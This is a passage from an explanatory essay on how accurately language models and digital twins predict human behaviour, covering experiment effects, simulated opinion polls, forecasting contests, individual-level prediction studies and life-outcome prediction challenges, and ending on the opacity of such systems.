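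The predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper on the same project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different number of effects (476). A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions and results lay exactly on a rising straight line. In the published study, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. The correlations remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online by the model's cutoff, so memory is unlikely to explain the result.

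However, the predicted effects were systematically too large, about twice the real size according to Steve Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study. This does no harm if a health agency only wants to know which of two letters will persuade more people to get vaccinated, but it matters a great deal if the agency must decide whether to send a letter at all. If the postage is worth paying only for a rise of at least 3 points, and the model predicts 4 when the true rise is 2, the agency will waste its money. The agency could halve every prediction, but a correction that works on average across 70 experiments may be wrong for the next one, so it would be wise to run a small trial first.

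GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which reported 606 effects, though the correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many interventions side by side, usually with the same goal. One possible reason for the lower correlations is that a model can score well across 70 unrelated experiments by predicting larger effects on topics where people change their minds more readily. In a megastudy the topic stays the same, so the model has to distinguish between interventions that may differ only slightly. Someone using a model to choose between ten versions of a reminder should expect the lower accuracy, because the task is the same.

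Most of this evidence concerns the answers Americans give after reading a text. It does not show how well GPT-4 would predict what people do weeks later, or what people in other countries would say. Bickley adds that the model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, and that combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The model and the human forecasters must therefore have made partly different mistakes, which is a reason to keep the human forecasters even where the model is equally accurate.

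Developers can also train a model for this task. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues finetuned models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In studies that were not in the training data, their best model's predictions were 36% more closely aligned with the distribution of human answers. The gain suggests that the technology can predict people's answers more accurately than general-purpose chatbots do.

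### Simulating an opinion poll

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really*. Pew had recently run three surveys on its panel of randomly selected US adults. It created a digital twin of each panel member in the comparison and asked the twin the same questions, nearly 300 in all.

According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the model received a profile of the panel member for each twin, covering age, income, county, religious attendance, past votes and much else, along with 71 further answers from a 2025 survey of political attitudes. GPT-5.1 then wrote an "expert reflection" on what the raw data in each profile might imply. The main results come from Claude Opus 4.6, set to low reasoning, which answered one question at a time with access to its earlier answers. Pew ran the three simulated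 surveys, of 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 people, after the human surveys had ended.

The estimates differed from the human results by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions. Sampling error cannot explain this, since it is typically only about 1 point in a random sample of 5,000 people. The average error was 16 points for Republicans and people who lean Republican, and 14 for Democrats and those who lean Democratic. But GPT-4 had predicted experiments better for Republican samples, so accuracy for a group in one kind of test does not guarantee accuracy in another.

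Comparing the twins with a simple baseline helps us judge how large an error of 12 points is. Pew asked when abortion should be legal and reported the share of respondents who chose each answer.

| | Legal in all cases | Legal in most | Illegal in most | Illegal in all | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 23% | 37% | 28% | 11% | |
| Digital twins | 13% | 49% | 37% | 0% | 10.5 points |
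| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 7.8 points |

Someone who knew nothing about American opinion and guessed 25% for each of the four answers would have had a smaller average error than the twins. But the twins came close on overall support for legal abortion in all or most cases, with 62% compared with the real 60%. Equal shares would have given 50%. A campaigner could have used the twins' result to find out which side had a majority, but would have been badly misled about how many people hold the strictest view. Pew picked this question to illustrate a fault, so we can't infer from it how often equal shares would have the smaller error.

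For questions that pollsters ask repeatedly, the obvious baseline is the previous poll. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that 37% of adults approved of President Trump's performance in January 2026 and 34% in April. The twins gave 46% both times, missing by 9 and 12 points. Pew's poll before January had found 40%, so repeating the previous poll's figure would have missed by 3 points both times. Nearly all of the twins' error came from Republicans, whose approval had fallen to 69% by April while their twins' approval stayed at 88%.

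One reason is that opinion can change after a model's training data end. The twins underestimated how many adults found it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces (17%, against an actual 38%), an issue that became controversial in the winter of 2025–26. They also overestimated support for American strikes on Iran, in a conflict that began in late February 2026. But the cutoff cannot fully explain the errors, because the average error was also 12 points on the more than 120 questions that had appeared in earlier surveys, regardless of how much opinion had changed.

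The twins' answers also varied too little. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) found that on 47% of questions there was at least one answer that no twin chose. This did not happen on any question in the human surveys. When asked how often they had trouble falling asleep, 98% of the twins answered "some days" or "rarely", while 30% of real adults said every day, most days or never. Stanford (2025) had already reported that the researcher Anthis listed a lack of variety and poor performance in new settings among the known weaknesses of simulated participants.

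The lack of variety within groups produced stereotypes. The twins' answers implied that 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup (the real share was 43%), 95% of Republicans had a favourable view of Israel (58%), and 86% of Democrats thought billionaires were bad for the country (45%). Each of these answers is fairly common in its group, but the model gave it for nearly everyone in the group.

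The twins also answered factual questions correctly more often than people did. For example, 98% identified a right that the First Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees, compared with 52% of adults, and 99% identified what NATO focuses on, compared with 56%. When a question offered "not sure" as an option, human participants were about four times as likely as the twins to choose it. To reproduce people's mistakes, Opus 4.6 had to predict that a particular person would answer wrongly even when it could answer correctly itself, and it rarely did so.

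The errors depended on which model was used. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports that on part of the January survey, the average error was 11.4 points for Opus 4.6 and 13.3 for GPT-5.1. The two models did well on almost entirely different questions. Opus estimated that 70% of Americans were dissatisfied with the state of the country, very close to the real 69%, while GPT estimated 100%. But GPT was only a point off the 56% who thought that most big issues had clear solutions, a share Opus estimated at 25%. Pew found no type of question on which one model was consistently better, so users could not have known in advance which to believe.

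These results are strong evidence against using such twins in place of a poll, but weaker evidence against language models' predictions about opinion in general. Pew notes that asking a model directly for a group's overall figure is generally more accurate. It chose twins to see where the errors arose. Asking for the distribution of answers also halved the error in the study by Jang and colleagues described earlier. A higher reasoning setting or a newer model might also do better, but someone would have to test this before relying on it.

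An election is a harder test because it records what people do. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic survey data with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. It measured how far each was from the actual margin between the two main parties, using root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. The synthetic data had an error of 8.3 points, but the polling averages, which came from surveys of real people, also had an error of 6.4. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and 14 races are too few to establish a difference of this size.

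### Why a model can rank messages well and misstate opinion

The results on experiments and polls are compatible. A model can misjudge the share of people who support a policy and still predict how that share differs between two groups, because an error common to both shares disappears when we subtract one from the other. Suppose researchers test two messages in favour of a new tax. If the model overestimates support by ten points for each message, its prediction of the difference between them will still be correct.

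| | Real support | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 40% | 60% |
| Message A | 44% | 68% |
| Message B | 41% | 62% |

The model's estimate is at least 20 points too high in every row, so it would be useless as a poll. But it correctly predicts that message A works better than message B. It also doubles their effects, as GPT-4 did on average, predicting 8 and 2 points when the real effects are 4 and 1.

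The subtraction helps only if the errors in the two conditions are similar. When GPT-5.1 puts dissatisfaction with the country at 100%, for example, no message can raise its estimate, so its predicted effect for a gloomy message will be zero or negative. In other cases, simulated answers look realistic in each condition but give the wrong difference between them.

Experiments are probably also easier for language models to predict because the prompt contains the message that participants read. The prediction depends on how people react to arguments of that kind, which may change little from year to year, whereas predicting presidential approval in April requires information about what happened in March.

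A lack of variety among simulated people could also explain some of the exaggeration. Suppose a message raises real support from 48% to 52%. If a model gave every simulated person the most common answer, its predicted support would rise from 0% to 100%. The predicted effect would be in the right direction but 25 times the real one. Actual models vary their answers more than this, but any tendency to favour the most common answer would still exaggerate the effect.

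### Forecasting contests

In forecasting contests, AI systems have come much closer to the best humans. Metaculus runs a contest in which developers' bots assign probabilities to future events, and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. The bots forecast before the outcomes exist and cannot see the professionals' forecasts, which guards against faults that can spoil a track record. According to its analysis of the spring 2026 round, Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then compared them with the professionals on 99 shared questions, using a scoring rule it had already established.

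Metaculus compares the two teams on a yes-or-no question using the probability each gave to what happened. The bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals'. A score of zero means that both teams gave the same probability, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for every round. The last column below converts each average into the probability the bots would have given the correct answer on a single yes-or-no question where the professionals gave it 80%.

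| Round | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The gap in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise about 94% of the time. But a real difference of a few points could have gone undetected. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot.

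In September 2026, an AI system also became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares success in such tournaments to exhibition results and treats strict head-to-head contests as better evidence. Its author works with an AI forecasting company.

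In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that systems which follow prediction markets will follow them even when they overreact to news. The company adds that AI has not matched superforecasters in its own work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. The Metaculus result is more convincing than either side's evidence, because both teams answered the same new questions in the same season.

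It is less clear how well these contests measure the ability to predict people. Many of the questions, including those about elections, depend on human choices. One Metaculus question was about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, which depends on hundreds of thousands of buyers. The contests are direct evidence about group predictions of this kind. But other questions are about whether a company will file a document by a certain date, and a system can do well on these by accounting for how slowly institutions move. FutureSearch found that in most of the cases where one recent model beat its rivals, that model had correctly predicted that something would not happen by a deadline.

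Contest systems can also draw on a great deal of public information, including news reports, official statistics and earlier polls. There are no news reports on whether Ruth will move to Oslo. The contests also don't usually test treatment effects. They include questions about how many cars Tesla will sell, but usually not about how many it would have sold at a lower price.

A contest score also measures the performance of a whole system, including its instructions, its sources and the way it combines several models. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus entered many well-known models with the same simple prompt and a news service. None finished in the top ten, and only one finished in the top twenty. A person who types a question into a chatbot therefore cannot assume that the answer will be as accurate as that of a winning bot that uses the same model. A system's method can affect its accuracy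 more than its choice of model. For example, a forecasting bot asked about Trump's approval in April could have looked up Pew's January figure and used it as a starting point. The digital twins had no access to that poll, and their estimate was 12 points too high.

### Correcting predictions with human answers

Researchers can also use a model's predictions without having to believe them. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) study randomised experiments in which the model predicts everyone's response but the researchers observe only some people's. The researchers use the observed responses to measure how far off the predictions are and correct for the error.

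Suppose an employer wants to know whether a housing allowance would make engineers more willing to move to Oslo. It assigns 10,000 engineers at random to two groups of 5,000, one of which will read an offer with the allowance and the other an offer without it. A model predicts every engineer's answer. The employer then interviews 400 engineers from each group, also chosen at random, and calculates

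corrected share = average prediction for the whole group + (share of interviewed people who say yes − average prediction for those same people).

| | Average prediction, all 5,000 | Average prediction, 400 interviewed | Interviewed who say yes | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the allowance | 60% | 61% | 41% | 40% |
| With the allowance | 70% | 69% | 44% | 45% |
| Effect | 10 points | 8 points | 3 points | 5 points |

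The estimated effect is 10 points using the model alone, 3 using the interviews alone, and 5 after correction. In the group without the allowance, the model's predictions were 20 points too high for the people interviewed, so the employer subtracts 20 points from the prediction for the whole group. In the group with the allowance, the employer subtracts 25. Based on the model's predictions, the people interviewed in the group without the allowance happened to be slightly keener than that group as a whole, and those interviewed in the group with it were slightly less keen than theirs.

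The method works even if the model is inaccurate, because random sampling makes the correction right on average. If the model's predictions were 50 points too high for everybody, the interviews would reveal that and the employer would subtract 50. But the people interviewed must be a random sample. If engineers with families tend to refuse the interview, the corrected figure will give too much weight to engineers without families.

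A correction for a whole population may also be wrong for the groups within it. In April, Pew's twins overstated Trump's approval by 12 points overall. Subtracting 12 points from each party's figure would have put his approval at 76% among Republicans, still 7 points too high, and at −4% among Democrats. Anyone who wants figures for separate groups has to interview enough people in each.

Bad predictions can still make the estimate less precise, so van Loon and Kanopka also consider methods that give predictions less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, these methods ignore predictions that have no correlation with people's answers, and the employer is left with its 400 interviews per group. If the correlation within each group is 0.5, the estimate is about as precise as one from 520 interviews per group, and if it is 0.8, about 970. These correlations are between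 predictions and answers for individual people, so a model that gets the overall share exactly right but predicts the same answer for every engineer would not reduce the number of interviews the employer needs.

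## The record on single persons

Ruth's friend can learn about engineers, but nothing about Ruth in particular, from a model that predicts the same answer for every engineer. To test whether models can do better, researchers compare each prediction with what that person answered or did. The results are much weaker than those for groups, which is easy to miss because the headline figures look high.

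### Floors and ceilings

Suppose a company reports that its digital twins choose the same survey answers as the people they represent 73% of the time. To judge this figure, we need a floor, which is the score of a baseline that uses no information about the individual, and a ceiling, which is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured both. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, which social scientists use widely, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers gave a language model what they knew about each person, except the answers it had to predict. These are their results for 150 questions, from a 2026 revision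 that used Claude Opus 5.5.

| Source of the predicted answers | Share that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twins built from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twins built from the interview | 69.4% |
| Twins built from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins scored 13.5 points above guessing the most common answer and 6.7 points below people's own consistency, so they closed two-thirds of the gap between those two scores. Twins built from demographic facts closed about a twentieth of it.

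The original version of this work became known for a figure of 85%. This is the twins' accuracy divided by people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers, not the share of answers the twins got right. In the 2026 results, the same ratio for interview-based twins is 69.4/79.5, or 87%. But predicting the most common answer for everyone would give 59.3/79.5, or 75%, without any information about any individual. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts the original ratio for twins built from demographic facts at about 70%, so the interview added roughly 15 points.

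People's consistency is a useful benchmark, but a predictor can exceed it. Suppose a woman randomly answers yes to a question 80% of the time. Two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always predicts yes for her will be right 80% of the time.

### The Columbia study

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), Peng, Gui and colleagues tested digital twins on questions that neither the people nor their twins had answered before. They made each twin by putting one person's answers from an existing dataset into a prompt for GPT-4.1. The people in the dataset were Americans who had answered over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences.

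The researchers then invited the same people to join 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods. 1,784 people took part, and the twins answered the same questions. The researchers had registered all 164 outcomes in advance.

For each answer, they calculated

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the person's answer and the twin's) / (range of the scale).

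If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A second measure, calculated for each outcome, is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. It is high if people who give higher answers than others have twins that also give higher answers than other twins.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
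|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score 0.629. The model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts. Adding hundreds of further answers raised accuracy by only 0.002, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

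They did improve the correlation, from 0.145 to 0.197. But squaring 0.197 gives about 0.04, so the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. As Peng and colleagues note, this is about as strong as the relation between height and intelligence. (The model's correlation without personal data was above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

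### Why correlation can rise while accuracy stands still

Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people with similar demographics who rate, from 1 to 7, how much they feel a lack of control.

| | First person | Second person | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answer | 2 | 4 | |
| Twin built from demographic facts | 3 | 3 | 1 point |
| Twin built from all the answers | 3 | 5 | 1 point |

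The extra information puts the two people in the right order, but each prediction is still one point off. Similarly, in the real data for this question, giving the model all the answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Correlation is the measure that matters for ranking people. A charity that can phone only 100 of its 1,000 donors needs to know who is most likely to give. If a model's predictions are too high by the same amount for everyone, the same donors will still rank highest.

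Ruth's friend wants to know about one person, so he needs the prediction to be close to the truth. He could know that Ruth is keener than a colleague and still not know whether she will go. If he has past predictions and outcomes for other people, he can correct an error that is the same for everyone, but the correlation r between predictions and outcomes across people limits how much he can improve the prediction. With the best straight-line correction, the typical error (the root mean square) is √(1 − r²) times the error from predicting the average for everyone. The error is therefore only 2% smaller when r = 0.2, and 17% smaller when r = 0.555.

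Park and colleagues' original study reported correlations much higher than 0.2, but Peng and colleagues point out that it calculated them differently, across questions for each person. A model can score well on this measure by predicting the average answer to each question for everyone, because people in general give higher answers to some questions than to others.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Correlation with the predictions |
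|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for everyone | 2 | 4 | 6 | |
| Ruth's answers | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.94 |
| A colleague's answers | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.87 |

Both correlations are high, but the predictions don't distinguish Ruth from her colleague. In the 2026 revision, twins built from demographic facts correlated at 0.73 with people's scores on five personality traits, but predicting the average score for everyone gave the same average error.

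Other researchers have found the same contrast with different models. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several recent open models on the data behind the Columbia twins. Correlations across questions were medium to large, but most correlations across people were below 0.30. Wang, Hunt and colleagues found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) that twins can also reproduce average experimental effects while containing little information about which people differ from the average. Shuffling a set of twins' answers at random among the people would leave every average unchanged, but the answers would no longer be evidence about any particular person.

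### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also found five patterns in the errors. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins were too much alike. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal data (0.175 of the scale away) than to those of the people the twins represented (0.252).

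The second problem is stereotyping. The full twins' answers differed by only 0.132 of the scale from those of twins built from demographic facts, which suggests that the model relied heavily on traits such as age and party and made little use of the other answers. These distances are weaker evidence than they look. People's answers vary partly at random, so even an excellent predictor would miss some of them, while two sets of model answers can be very close. The accuracy figures are better evidence of stereotyping, because they show almost no gain from the full data.

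The third is representation bias. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The fourth is ideological bias. The twins' answers showed more faith that people are fair and trustworthy than their human counterparts' answers did, and were more favourable to technology. For example, they were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and treated targeted advertising as less intrusive.

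The fifth is hyper-rationality. The twins knew facts that people did not, and they were more likely to choose the answer a careful reasoner would give. People often stick with the default option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a new one designed to test it, which suggests that the model was reproducing a published finding, a form of leakage. Ruth's twin might therefore weigh the salary against the rent and accept the offer, when Ruth would put off replying until it lapsed.

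### Newer models and richer data

The Columbia researchers checked whether the choice of model explained the weak results. They tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on earlier answers from the same group of people. The best result, an average correlation of only 0.232, came from the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to the minimum. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, did worse.

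They also trained a conventional statistical model separately for each question, using other participants' answers to that question. Even when trained on 650 people's answers, the model had a correlation below 0.29. The twins did as well as the model did when it was trained on about 180 people, although they were given nobody's answers to the new questions. This is an achievement, and a researcher who wants a rough ranking might save the cost of a small study. But the conventional model's low correlation also suggests that the 500 answers contained limited information about how people would answer the new questions.

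Park and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2026. Twins built from demographic facts agreed with the actual person 61% of the time and with a twin that had no personal data 75% of the time. With the interview and survey answers added, they agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the no-data twin 64% of the time. The richer data also roughly halved seven of the eight measured distortions, but did not reduce hyper-rationality.

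A better model may be part of the reason, but the questions also differed. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. Even so, the interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. In the Columbia studies, the earlier answers had less bearing on many of the questions. Ruth's twin should therefore be more accurate with data on her family, debts and past moves than with data on her taste in luxury goods. Park and two co-authors founded Simile, the company that hopes to predict behaviour in any situation, but only after they had collected the data.

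Developers have also begun to train models specifically on human behaviour. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a model called Chiron on data that included 288,307 personal records and 1.4 million decisions. They report that it predicts individual behaviour up to 28.4% better than leading general-purpose models. The gain is relative, so its importance depends on the starting point. For example, it would raise a correlation of 0.20 to only 0.26.

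One good test of whether a model uses what it has learned about a person is to give it someone else's data. *Before You Say It* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns in a person's everyday conversations and predicts what that person will say next. Another language model, whose rankings closely matched those of human raters, scored the predictions. Using the person's own patterns raised the average score from 0.463 to 0.597, while using those of a randomly chosen participant left it almost unchanged at 0.460.

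### What a better twin could still get right

Some of the twins' errors may be unavoidable because people do not always give the same answer twice. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) estimated how much of the error is unavoidable by reanalysing the Columbia data and three other datasets. They subtracted the average answer to each question from every person's answer, leaving the person's deviation, such as supporting a policy 2 points more than average.

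Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's predictions in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. The participants whose data were used to build the Columbia twins had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. From these repeated answers, the researchers estimated that 61% of the variation in people's deviations from the average answer was stable and 39% was noise. The twins' predictions accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

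A simple statistical model did better with the same personal records when it could also learn from other people's answers to each question, accounting for 15% of the variation. If we assume it captured everything the twins did, the variation divides roughly as follows.

| Part of the variation in people's deviations | Share |
|---|---|
| Predicted by the twins | 5% |
| Predicted only by the statistical model | 10% |
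| Stable, but predicted by neither | 46% |
| Noise | 39% |

A better method could clearly capture the 10%, because the information is in the records. It is less clear whether a better model could find more of the 46% in the same records or whether researchers would have to collect other information. Most of the stable variation was specific to a combination of person and question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. General facts about a person are often no help in predicting such tastes. The twins accounted for 13.4% of the variation on questions about support for policies, but only 0.4% on most of the others.

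Training a model on human answers did not solve this problem. In the Columbia data, it raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the twins became worse at predicting how particular people differed from the average. Similarly, in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), many models had a low average error on personality questionnaires because they stayed close to typical scores. Only a few combinations of model and trait, mostly with GPT-4, showed clear signs of predicting the individual.

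### From answers to acts

Survey answers have little consequence for the people who give them, so a model that predicts them may fail to predict choices when something is at stake. Park and colleagues had participants play five games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with another player or whether to trust one. The researchers put all choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error of the predictions.

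| Source of the predicted choices | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| The average choice, for everyone | 0.28 |
| Twins built from demographic facts | 0.27 |
| Twins built from the interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The same people two weeks later | 0.21 |

The interviews and survey answers that had improved predictions of attitudes by 12 points did not improve predictions here. People's own choices were fairly consistent, so they could in principle have been predicted. The researchers suggest that interviews may show what people value but not how they act on it when money or reputation is involved.

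Predicting what will happen in someone's life is harder still. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020. It used a study that followed thousands of American children born around 2000, many to unmarried mothers. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams took part. They received data from the first nine years of each child's life and predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

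The score was R², which is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone).

Scores run from 0, for predicting the average, to 1, for perfect predictions. The best score for grades was 0.19, although the teams had almost 13,000 facts about each family. The typical error was therefore 90% (the square root of 1 − 0.19) of the error from predicting the average grade for every child. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) puts the best scores at around 0.2 for several outcomes. The winning models were only modestly better than a regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

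Six outcomes are too few to show that lives in general are hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model was no better than predicting the average. The chosen model's R² was typically only 0.01 higher than that of a model that used a single fact.

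Some outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes change slowly or can largely be inferred from earlier measurements. For height, predictions based only on the child's sex and height relative to other children at age nine matched those of the complex models.

Cantrell and colleagues used established methods, and newer methods or other data might do better. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models using essays predicted people's cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. But the participants were all born in Britain in 1958, and a prediction can be better than those alternatives and still not be accurate enough to rely on for one person. *The Benchmarking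 Epistemology* (2025) concludes that the Challenge showed only that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, not that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

### Why errors remain

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They chose many of them because the child's grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

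E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²].

Here Y is the outcome, X is the recorded information and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, which arises because people with identical records have different outcomes. The second is learning error, which arises when the model's prediction differs from the true average for people with those records.

We can calculate both errors for the engineers who, like Ruth, had refused a job abroad before. Half of them accepted the new offer, but the model that used only occupation gave them an 80% chance of accepting. Given their occupation and earlier refusal, the learning error is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 and the irreducible error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Correcting the prediction to 50% removes the learning error, but no method can remove the irreducible error without more information about the engineers.

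In the interviews, Lundberg and colleagues found several sources of irreducible error, including events that happened after the researchers had collected the data. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died, and she eventually dropped out of school. Charles was predicted to have a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75, because that term he was taking online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother found out.

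Other facts existed at the time, but the survey missed them. Lola's average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04, and an elderly neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt had all helped her family a great deal. The survey also recorded some facts too coarsely. Hennessey had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options, but the survey did not record that they fought physically or that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

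Irreducible error is therefore irreducible only for a given set of facts. A survey that asked about neighbours and grandparents might have improved the prediction for Lola, but no survey of nine-year-olds could have recorded what would happen to Bella's father. Adding questions can also raise learning error, because a model then has fewer similar cases to learn from. Surveying more people reduces learning error but does not change irreducible error.

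*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition that tested how much predictions improve with larger datasets and newer methods. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models were trained on survey data from 987 people, and others on official records of about 4 million. The score, F1, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of people predicted to have a child who did so, and R is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. A perfect score is 1.

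| Model | Survey data | Official records |
|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| People's stated plans for children | 0.64 | |
| Best model submitted | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated limit from chance in conception and pregnancy | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The best survey model identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did. The scores in the two columns are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. But when the researchers tested the best model of each kind on the same people, the one that used official records had the larger error. Adding more people beyond the first 100,000 had improved its score little, so a shortage of cases was not the main problem.

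Newer methods did not improve the predictions either. One team used a version of life2vec, a model trained on records of the lives of six million Danes (*LifeSentence*, 2026). Another trained a language model on life histories written out as text. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of a conventional method. The five best models that used official records all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

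To estimate how much of the error was due to chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership, plans for children and biological chance determined who had a child. Couples trying to conceive took a random amount of time to succeed, some pregnancies ended early and contraception sometimes failed. Even a model with all the relevant facts about these simulated people could not score 1. The limit in the table is the score such a model would get, and it is a range because the simulations made different assumptions about how many births result from failed contraception.

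A better model might not be able to close the whole gap between 0.76 and the limit, because the simulation left out other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner or losing a job. Including them would lower the limit further, by an amount nobody has measured. The study does show that a good part of the remaining error comes from something other than the biology of reproduction.

Ruth's case is easier in one respect, because she will decide within a month, and Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions over very short periods to be more accurate. The Dutch results also suggest that the most helpful fact for the friend would be what Ruth says she intends to do, so he should find that out before he pays for a more elaborate twin. A model that used only people's stated plans for children beat 62% of the survey models, and two of the submitted models became much less accurate when the researchers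 removed those plans from the data.

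## Whether one must know how a prediction was made

None of the tests described so far requires knowing how a system made its predictions. But many people would hesitate to believe that Ruth has an 80% chance of accepting if nobody could explain where the 80% came from, and philosophers disagree about whether this hesitation is reasonable.

### Opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to anyone who does not know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. A person may have no access to the steps, for example because the computer discards them as it goes, or may have access to every step but be unable to check them all.

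Publishing a model's code makes it available to inspect, but the calculation may still be too long for a person to check. If a language model performs 100 billion multiplications to produce one word, someone checking one per second would need more than 3,000 years. In other cases secrecy is the only obstacle, as when a company withholds a formula that anyone could check in a minute.

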